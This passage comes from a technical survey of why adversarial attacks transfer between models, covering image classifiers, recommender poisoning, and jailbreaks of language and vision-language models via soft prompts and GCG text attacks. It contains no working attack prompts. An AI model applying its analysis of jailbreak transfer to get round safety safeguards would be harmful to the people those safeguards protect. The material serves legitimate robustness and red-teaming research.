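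The random noise of Gubri and colleagues moves the surrogate much further, but not towards any victim. In a space with 25.6 million dimensions, a random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the direction of a given victim. If that victim were 100 away, moving the surrogate by 25 at a right angle would leave the victim about 103 away. None of these methods can bring a ResNet-50 surrogate closer to Inception v3 or a transformer, because the distance between their parameters is undefined.

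The attacks work best with a small radius. If they worked by covering the region where victims lie, increasing the radius should help until it was large enough to reach them. For Witches' Brew, He and colleagues found a success rate of 76.5% at a radius of 0.01, 82.1% at 0.1 and 69.3% at 0.5. The last rate is lower than without the parameter step. They took their usual radius of 0.05 from the default in the training method of Foret and colleagues.

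The best radius seems to depend on how much change the surrogate tolerates. Gubri and colleagues found that, against the same victims, noise worked best at a radius of about 25 for their ordinary ResNet-50 and about 50 for the average of their further-trained models, which has a much flatter loss.

A WRMF model retrained on the same data may lie very close to the WRMF surrogate once we rotate its embeddings, so the inference could hold for this one victim if we measure distance after alignment. But the parameter step helped least on this victim, raising the hit rate by 5%. It helped more on BPR, which trains on a different loss, and on LightGCN, which computes its scores differently.

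Random noise raised the success rate by 15 points on ResNet-50, the victim similar to the surrogate, and by only 1 point on Inception v3. A defender of the proximity argument could cite this difference, but the relative increases were closer, at 34% and 25%. The models from further training multiplied the success rate by 2.1 on ResNet-50 and by 4.8 on Inception v3, so their relative gain was larger on the less similar victim.

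The borrowed deviations are also hard to reconcile with proximity. Independently trained networks usually have their hidden units in different orders, so a deviation taken from one unit ends up on an unrelated unit in the other network. The deviation is then unlikely to point towards a victim, yet it still works better than random noise. It may help because it preserves how much the weights in each layer vary, though Gubri and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

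### Overfitting, averaged gradients and flat attacks

A simpler explanation is that changing the parameters makes it harder for the attack to overfit to the surrogate. When the weights keep changing, the attack can't exploit details that depend on their exact values, so the optimisation has to rely more on weaknesses that persist across the changes. Other models are more likely to share these weaknesses, even if their parameters are far from the surrogate's.

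Averaging is one way this could work. In a made-up example, the surrogate's gradient with respect to the image has three perpendicular parts. The first has length 1 and also works on the victim. The second has length 2 and is specific to this surrogate but unaffected by noise in the weights. The third has length 2.2 and changes at random with the noise. The table shows how much of an attack of length 1 points in the direction that works on the victim.

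| Models used for the gradient | Useful part of the attack |
|---|---|
| One model | 0.32 |
| 50 noisy copies of one model | 0.44 |
| 50 independently trained models | 0.92 |

Averaging over noisy copies helps because their random parts mostly cancel, but every copy keeps the part that is specific to the original surrogate. Averaging over independent models cancels that part as well. This would explain why extra initialisations still helped He and colleagues after they added the parameter step. The calculation does not use the distance between surrogate and victim.

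Several ablations by Gubri and colleagues support the averaging explanation. When they moved the surrogate once in a random direction and built the whole attack there, none of the ten directions they tried improved transfer. Transfer improved only when they added new noise at each step. Similarly, none of the 40 models from further training was consistently better than the original when used alone, and most were worse, but using them in turn doubled the success rate on ResNet-50. The exact models do not seem to matter much, because random mixtures of their deviations did about as well.

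Varying the gradient is not enough by itself to improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues also added random noise directly to the gradient with respect to the image, without changing the weights, and transfer did not improve at any noise level. They explain that weight noise disturbs the gradient most in the directions where the gradient is most sensitive to the weights, while direct noise disturbs all directions equally.

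Their explanation of why the method works emphasises flatness. They suppose that the surrogate's and victim's losses, as functions of the image, have similar shapes but are slightly shifted from each other. For example, let the image have a single adjustable value x, and let the surrogate's classification loss have a narrow peak of height 10 at x = 1 and a broad peak of height 6 at x = 3. The loss falls by 40 per unit of distance from the narrow peak until it reaches zero, and by 2 per unit near the broad one. An attacker who looks only at the surrogate chooses x = 1. If the victim's loss is the same curve shifted by 0.3, its loss is zero at x = 1 but still 5.4 at x = 3.

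This shift is between the models' loss surfaces over images, so the explanation does not require their parameters to be close. Gubri and colleagues consider the explanation most plausible when the two models have the same or a similar architecture. As evidence, they plotted the loss on planes through an original image and two altered versions, and averaged the plots over 500 images. Attacks built on the original ResNet-50 sat on sharp peaks of its loss, while attacks built on the 40 models sat in wide regions of high loss. The ResNet-50 victim's surface looked like a shifted version of the 40 models' surface.

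But flatness cannot be the whole explanation. A single model from the further training has a flatter loss than the original and produces flatter attacks, yet the original is usually the better surrogate. The average of the 40 models does much better than any of them alone. Either account could explain this, because the average model's loss is flatter still and its gradient approximates the average gradient of the 40 models.

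Averaging is a less natural explanation for the attacks of Xie and colleagues and of He and colleagues, because they use a single shifted model in each round. To a first approximation, their step penalises attacks whose loss is sensitive to the parameters. A loss that is sensitive to the parameters also tends to be sensitive to the input. Chen and colleagues found that the lengths of the loss's gradients with respect to each are strongly correlated across altered and unaltered images. The step may therefore produce flatter attacks as a side effect.

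For recommenders, the parameter step may also help by making the fake users more varied, which might let them influence more kinds of recommender. In a plot by Xie and colleagues, RevAdv's fake users form tight clusters, but adding the parameter step spreads them out among the real users. The existing attack DADA aims for diversity directly. On LightGCN, the parameter step added less than half as much to DADA's hit rate as to RevAdv's, which suggests that DADA and the parameter step have partly the same effect. On BPR, though, the step added almost the same amount to both.

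A control with random steps would help separate these explanations. In each round, the attacker would replace the step in the worst direction with one of the same length in a new random direction. If most of the gain remained, variation among the surrogates would be the likely cause. If the gain disappeared, it would depend on the attack's sensitivity in the worst direction. Neither result would show that the victims lie within the radius.

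## Explanations that do not need nearby parameters

Two models with distant parameters, or even different architectures, may still compute nearly the same function, have losses that rise in similar directions when the input changes, or have learned the same patterns from the data. Researchers have used each of these similarities to explain transfer.

### Equal outputs from rotated representations

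Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, consider two networks that give the same output for every input but represent inputs differently. The first maps an input x to an internal representation φ(x), a list of n numbers, and outputs the dot product w·φ(x), where w is a list of weights. The second uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix such as a rotation.

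If the attacker adds a change δ to the input, the second network's output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = w·(QQ⁻¹φ(x + δ)) = w·φ(x + δ),

which is the first network's output. Every attack on the input therefore transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds δ to the internal representation, the second network's output becomes

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x) + δ) = w·φ(x) + w·(Qδ).

The first network's output changes by w·δ, so the two effects agree only when w·(Qδ) = w·δ.

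For a given length, the most harmful change to the first network's representation points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is R = w·(Qw)/‖w‖². When Q is a rotation or reflection, R is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. If Q is random, R averages zero, and its typical size is about √(2/(πn)). This is about 1.2% for n = 4,096, a common number of dimensions in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. R is also negative half the time, which means the change pushes the second network's output in the opposite direction from the one the attacker intended.

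By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the typical share falls only as 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions. They write that the harm falls exponentially with n, but that rate applies to the chance of exceeding any fixed share. For a share of 10% in 4,096 dimensions, this chance is below three in a billion.

We can also relate R to parameter distance. If Q is a rotation, both weight vectors have length ‖w‖, and if they lie a distance D apart, then

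R = 1 − D²/(2‖w‖²).

The distance between these weights therefore determines exactly how much of the effect transfers for an attack on the representation, but it makes no difference for an attack on the input. The mirror-image recommender is the extreme case, with R = −1, because adding a vector to a user's embedding has opposite effects on the original model and its mirror image.

The proof shows that transfer doesn't require nearby parameters. But it assumes that the networks compute the same function, so it doesn't explain why separately trained networks respond alike to altered inputs. Fort and colleagues found that networks trained with different seeds label many images differently, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation.

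### Attacks on the representations of trained models

Gupta and colleagues tested the distinction on ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, which differed only in their random seeds. They looked for a single change that would make a network classify 20 images of one class as another, and applied it either to the pixels or to the activations of an inner layer. Pixel changes built on some of the networks worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. Activation changes worked on the networks used to build them but rarely on the others. Some changes to the first layer's activations transferred a little, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much there. Building the attack on up to seven networks at once did not help.

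The pixel changes may have been unusually large. The permitted sizes ranged from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, even the smallest of these is about four times the 16/255 that many transfer studies allow. The ReLU units in these networks rule out arbitrary rotations between layers, but separately trained networks order their units differently, which could have a similar effect. If this is why the attacks on activations failed, they should transfer better once the two networks' units are matched.

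For language models, the attack on the representation is a soft prompt, a list of freely chosen vectors placed before the vectors that represent the words of a request. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a model comply with harmful requests, then tested each one on other models that use vectors of the same length. Across eight models, the soft prompts hardly ever made the other models' answers more harmful. Their effect on the original model also varied a lot between optimisation runs, which weakens the comparison.

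Soft prompts did transfer between versions of the same model. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters on three datasets and saved checkpoints along the way, which gave them 13 versions including the original. Many soft prompts worked as well on another version as on the one they were built for.

They then compared the models' internal representations of the same 100 texts. The average cosine similarity was above 0.9 for any two of the 13 versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. They also computed centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that rotation does not change. CKA was above 0.99 between the versions and ranged from about 0.4 to 0.99 between independent models. The independent pairs with the highest values seem to arrange the texts in nearly the same pattern but with a different orientation, much like the two networks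 in the proof.

The fine-tuned relatives also have nearby parameters, so this experiment cannot separate aligned representations from parameter proximity. A symmetry could help here too, because rotating one relative's residual stream, including its word vectors, would not change the model's answer to any text. Text attacks would still transfer to the rotated model, but soft prompts should stop working.

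### Images in vision-language models

Gupta and colleagues use the same distinction to explain why Schaeffer and colleagues' image jailbreaks failed to transfer. In the models they attacked, a connector turns the image encoder's output into vectors that enter the language model alongside the word vectors. Gupta and colleagues argue that text is the real input of such a model and that an image acts more like a change to its representation.

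To test this, they used GCG to build text attacks on pairs of vision-language models from a collection of 16, and tried them on the other 14 without any image. Success ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher when the victim contained the same language model as the surrogates, while sharing an image encoder made little difference. They also compared the models' representations of 100 ordinary images. Just after the connector, no two models had similar representations, but in the last layer, those built on the same language model did. When they optimised the connector's output directly against the language model, ignoring the pixels, the resulting attacks transferred.

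These results make the connector a likely obstacle, but the proof does not explain why. An image is an input to the whole vision-language model, so a pixel attack would transfer perfectly between two models that computed the same function, even if their connectors worked differently. When an attack fails to transfer, the models must respond differently to the altered image. Gupta and colleagues also suggest that the attacker's goal matters, which is consistent with the success of Nie and colleagues' pixel attacks on commercial models.

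### The angle between input gradients

An attack can transfer between models that compute different functions if their losses rise in similar directions. Demontis and colleagues analyse this with a linear approximation of the victim's classification loss ℓ_v. For a small input change δ,

ℓ_v(x + δ) ≈ ℓ_v(x) + δ·∇ℓ_v(x),

where the gradient is with respect to the input. The attacker does not know this gradient and moves the input by a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient instead. If the angle between the two gradients is θ, the victim's loss rises by about

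ε‖∇ℓ_v(x)‖ cos θ.

With the victim's own gradient, the rise would be ε‖∇ℓ_v(x)‖. The cosine is therefore the share of the white-box effect that transfers.

The cosine between the surrogate's weights, (0.8, 0.6), and the first victim's, (0.28, 0.96), is 0.8. A step of 0.75 therefore lowers that victim's score by 0.60 instead of 0.75, which is why the attack failed. The distant victim, with weights (8, 6), has a gradient in exactly the same direction as the surrogate's, so the angle correctly predicts that the attack has its full effect, while parameter distance does not.

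Demontis and colleagues derive three quantities that should influence transfer: the length of the victim's gradient, the cosine between the victim's and surrogate's gradients, and how much the loss varies when the attacker retrains the surrogate on another sample of data from the same source. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may exploit an accident of one training run. The same analysis covers poisoning, where the gradient measures how the victim's loss on clean data responds to changes in the poisoned data, including their effect on the trained parameters.

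In their main experiment, the models had to distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They trained the surrogate and the victim on separate sets of 5,900 images. Across pairs of models, the transfer attack tended to come closer to the white-box attack when the cosine was higher. Strongly regularised surrogates, which have smoother losses, were the best on average, even when trained on only a fifth of the data. For poisoning, the best surrogates were generally those regularised about as strongly as the victim.

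In some poisoning tests, an attack built on a surrogate did more damage than one built on the victim itself. Under the linear formula this could not happen, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Demontis and colleagues explain that a smoother surrogate can guide the optimisation past poor local solutions, an effect that a single gradient cannot capture.

Some victims, such as random forests, have no useful gradient. In one forest, a tree tested whether a feature was above 0.002. An attack built on another model raised that feature from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's output. An attack that changes nearly every pixel a little will cross many such thresholds. This may be why the random forests that Katzir and Elovici tested were much easier to fool than networks with the surrogate's design.

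Attacks can transfer between neural networks even when the cosine between their input gradients is small. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) measured an average cosine of 0.141 between the input gradients of a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. That is ten times the typical cosine between random directions in 3,072 dimensions, but the gradients are still about 82 degrees apart. Even so, 71.4% of the attacks built on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-16, with pixels changed by at most 8 of 255 levels. In the linear approximation, a cosine this small gives the attack the effect of a white-box attack about a seventh of its size, which is often enough because ordinary networks are so fragile.

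### Bounds from gradient similarity and input smoothness

The gradient at the original image is a poor predictor of the loss further away if the gradient changes quickly. *TRS* (2021) therefore uses both gradient similarity and input smoothness to derive lower and upper bounds on how often an attack transfers. We write κ for the largest rate at which either model's input gradient can change, to distinguish it from the parameter smoothness β.

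The lower bound simplifies if the attack always makes the surrogate output the chosen label and neither model makes mistakes on clean inputs:

P(transfer) ≥ 1 − (ε + c_s)/(ε + c_v) − ε√(2 − 2S)/(ε + c_v).

Here S is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over all inputs and labels. Both c_s and c_v start from a model's lowest loss on any label after the attack, minus its loss on the chosen label before the attack. For the surrogate, c_s is the largest value, over all inputs, of this difference plus κε²/2, divided by the length of the surrogate's gradient. For the victim, c_v is the smallest value, over all inputs, of the difference minus κε²/2, divided by the length of the victim's gradient.

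Suppose the victim is an exact copy of the surrogate, so that every attack transfers. Then S is 1 and the last term disappears. c_s and c_v are now the maximum and minimum of the same quantity, and the curvature terms widen the gap between them. When ε + c_v is positive, as the proof's use of Markov's inequality requires, the first fraction is therefore at least 1. The bound is then at most zero, so it does not guarantee any successful transfer even between identical models.

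It also requires very similar gradients. Since c_v is normally negative, the last term exceeds 1 unless S is above 0.5, so the two models' gradients would have to lie within 60 degrees of each other for every input. The gradients of ResNet-18 and VGG-16 are much further apart than that even on average, although most attacks transferred between them.

The upper bound is

P(transfer) ≤ (ξ_s + ξ_v)/(ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S′)/2)) − κε²),

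where ξ_s and ξ_v are the models' average losses on clean data, ℓ_min is the lowest loss that either model gives the chosen label on any clean input, B is the largest length of either gradient, and S′ is the highest cosine. It applies only when the denominator is positive. As an example, let both average losses be 0.05 and ℓ_min be 4, and start from an ε for which εB = 1 and κε² = 0.1.

| Size of the input change | Bound if S′ = 0 (perpendicular gradients) | Bound if S′ = 1 (identical direction) |
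|---|---|---|
| ε | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| 2ε | 54% | none |
| 3ε | none | none |

For the smallest change, the bound is low even when the gradients point the same way, because the attack barely works on either model and there is little to transfer. An attack that reduces the loss for the chosen label from 4 to 0.2 requires εB to be at least 3.8. The denominator is then negative unless the gradients point in nearly opposite directions everywhere, so the bound gives no information about the attacks that usually interest researchers.

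The experiments in *TRS* are more informative than its bounds. They test ensembles of networks trained to resist attacks against an attacker with full access to the ensemble. On handwritten digits, ensembles trained only to have perpendicular gradients classified none of the images correctly under one standard iterative attack. Also penalising long gradients at each image raised accuracy to 73.4%, and penalising them throughout a neighbourhood of each image raised it to 93.0%. Perpendicular gradients at the original image are evidently not enough to stop one attack from fooling several networks. However, the penalty also makes each network more robust by itself, so the gain is not all due to reduced transfer.

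### Why slightly robust surrogates work better

Zhang and colleagues use gradient similarity and smoothness to explain why adversarial training against small input changes makes a network a better surrogate, but training against larger changes makes it worse again. In one test, they built attack images on ResNet-50 surrogates trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet and sent them to Alibaba's commercial classifier. The attacks succeeded on 52.2% of images with an ordinary surrogate, 82.6% with a slightly robust one, and 60.0% with a more robust one.

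"Why Does Little Robustness Help?" found that adversarial training makes the surrogate's loss smoother with respect to the input but also makes its gradients less similar to those of ordinary networks. Most of the smoothing comes with the first small increase in robustness, while gradient similarity keeps falling, so transfer improves at first and then declines. The paper suggests that similarity falls because the perturbed training images no longer look like samples of the original data.

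Other kinds of training help separate the two influences. The table shows attacks crafted on ResNet-18 surrogates, again with changes of at most 8 of 255 levels, and the surrogates' average cosine similarity with VGG-16.

| Training of the surrogate | Cosine with VGG-16 | Attacks that fool VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| Penalty on the length of the input gradient | 0.139 | 93.2% |
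| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.196 | 94.1% |
| Sharpness-aware minimization and a penalty on the outputs' sensitivity to the input | 0.219 | 96.6% |

The penalty on the input gradient raised transfer success by 22 points without improving the cosine similarity between the surrogate's and victim's gradients, so its benefit must come from something else, most likely smoothness. Sharpness-aware minimization, the training method of Foret and colleagues, brought the surrogate's gradients closer to those of VGG-16, although parameter distance is undefined between the two architectures. Zhang and colleagues speculate that a network trained this way behaves like an average over many networks, but they call this explanation intuitive.

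Training with Mix-Up had the opposite effect. A mild version lowered the success rate on VGG-16 from 71.4% to 49.1%, and a strong version lowered it to 27.6%. Such methods often make a network more accurate on new images, but that accuracy does not necessarily make it a better surrogate.

Across all the CIFAR-10 surrogates, the correlation between gradient similarity and success was between 0.86 and 0.92 for changes of up to 4 levels, depending on the victim. For changes of up to 16 levels, it fell to between 0.59 and 0.82, while the correlation between smoothness and success rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. This makes sense, because the gradient at the original image stays a good guide over a longer distance only if it changes slowly. Together, gradient similarity and smoothness accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in success on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on the ImageNet subset.

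An attacker can measure smoothness on the surrogate, but measuring gradient similarity requires the victim. Zhang and colleagues instead compare surrogates trained in different ways and choose a training method whose surrogates have gradients that agree well with those of most others. They justify this with the triangle inequality for angles, which is too weak at the angles involved. If two networks' gradients are each at 82 degrees to a third network's, the inequality only guarantees that they are within 164 degrees of each other, so the evidence that the method works is experimental.

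### Changing only the victim's training

*Tuning for Two Adversaries* refines the upper bound by giving the surrogate and the victim separate values for gradient length and smoothness. The bound now has a separate fraction for each model, and both denominators must be positive. The paper concludes that a less smooth victim is better protected against transfer attacks.

The formula does not support this by itself. If the victim's gradient changes faster, the victim's denominator shrinks and the bound rises. The conclusion holds only if gradient similarity falls enough to compensate, and the paper relies on measurements for that step.

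Its experiments do show that the victim's learning rate has a large effect on transfer. The attacks came from ten surrogates with various architectures, and the victim was a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 at different learning rates. At a learning rate of 0.1, the victim classified 95% of clean images correctly but none of the attacked ones. At 0.0001, it classified 83% of clean images and 48% of attacked ones correctly. Under a query-based attack, however, the lower learning rate reduced accuracy from 26% to 13%. Since the lower rate made the victim more vulnerable to direct attack but less vulnerable to transferred attacks, transfer cannot depend only on how easy the victim is to attack directly.

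### Flat attacks and distributions of models

The flatness explanation of Gubri and colleagues assumes that the victim's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's. In general, the victim's loss at an altered image x′ is

ℓ_v(x′) = ℓ_s(x′) + [ℓ_v(x′) − ℓ_s(x′)].

Flatness describes how ℓ_s behaves near x′ but does not limit the gap in brackets. If the surrogate has a broad peak that the victim lacks, an attack at its centre fails however broad the peak is. *Transferability Bound Theory* (Fan et al., 2024) also shows that greater flatness does not guarantee better transfer.

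Another approach treats the victim as a random draw from a distribution of models. Let P be the distribution that the attacker's surrogates come from and V the distribution of possible victims. For a fixed attack,

failure rate on V ≤ failure rate on P + TV(P, V).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. The inequality follows from this definition because "the attack fails" is one such event. It requires no smoothness assumption, and P and V can be distributions over the functions the models compute, so parameter symmetries do not matter.

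An attacker can estimate the failure rate on P by training new surrogates and testing the attack on them, but can't measure TV(P, V), because it depends on how the victim's developer trains models. If one distribution contains only ResNets and the other only transformers, the two may have no function in common, in which case the distance is 1 and the bound is vacuous. More varied surrogates may bring P closer to V, which would help explain why ensembles often improve transfer.

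### Features that models share

The explanations so far do not account for why separately trained models should have similar input gradients. One possible explanation is that the training data contain faint patterns that predict the labels but that people do not notice. Networks trained on similar data learn to use many of the same patterns, and an attack works by adding the patterns of one class to an image of another.

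In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested this idea directly. They used a trained classifier to alter each training image slightly until the classifier gave it another label, then relabeled the image to match. Most of the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images classified ordinary test images far better than chance. The alterations must therefore have contained information useful for classifying real images, and the new network learned it without access to the first network's parameters. They also found that architectures that learned more from such data were easier to fool with attacks built on the original classifier.

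There is similar evidence for language models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell et al., 2025) reports that a jailbreak transfers more often when it works strongly on the surrogate and when the two models represent ordinary text in similar ways. To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained the surrogate to imitate the victim's answers to only harmless requests. Attacks built on the surrogate then transferred better. The image classifiers that Lukas and colleagues trained to copy another classifier's answers also inherited some of its weaknesses.

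Imitation changes many things about a model at once, so these experiments do not isolate particular features. The account also does not specify which of the available patterns a given network will use, so it predicts that some attacks will transfer but not how many.

### Two networks trained from different seeds

We can compare these explanations with parameter proximity using Katzir and Elovici's test of 100 VGG-19 victims, which differed from the surrogate only in their random seeds. The average altered image fooled 36% of the victims.

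| Explanation | What it implies for the 100 victims | What the attacker would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby parameters | about the same bound for all, too high to be useful | distance to the victim, smoothness in the parameters |
| Equal functions | every attack that fools the surrogate fools all of them | how the victim responds to altered images |
| Gradient alignment | success depends on both the image and the victim | the victim's input gradients |
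| Bounds from gradient similarity and smoothness | one bound for each victim, usually vacuous | the most extreme cosine over all inputs |
| Distribution of models | each image has its own success rate | how the victim's developer trains models |
| Shared features | some attacks transfer to each victim | which patterns both models use |

If only 36% of attacks transfer, the surrogate and victim cannot compute exactly the same function. The pixel changes of Gupta and colleagues transferred almost completely between models trained from different seeds, probably because the changes were much larger than Katzir and Elovici's. Shared features could explain both results, but they could also have explained many other success rates.

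Gradient alignment could explain why the same altered image fools some of the 100 networks and not others. An experimenter could test this by measuring the angle between the surrogate's gradient and each victim's gradient at every image, then checking whether the angles are smaller for the networks that the image fools. The attacker cannot run this test on an unknown victim.

The model-distribution bound has no unknown term, though, when the attacker knows the victim's architecture, data and training procedure and lacks only the seed. The surrogates and the victim then come from the same distribution, so TV(P, V) is zero. The attacker can train 100 new networks, not used to build the attack, and count how many the attack fools. If it fools 80, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, implies with 95% confidence that the attack has at least a 68% chance of fooling the victim.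 This calculation does not use the distance between any two networks.
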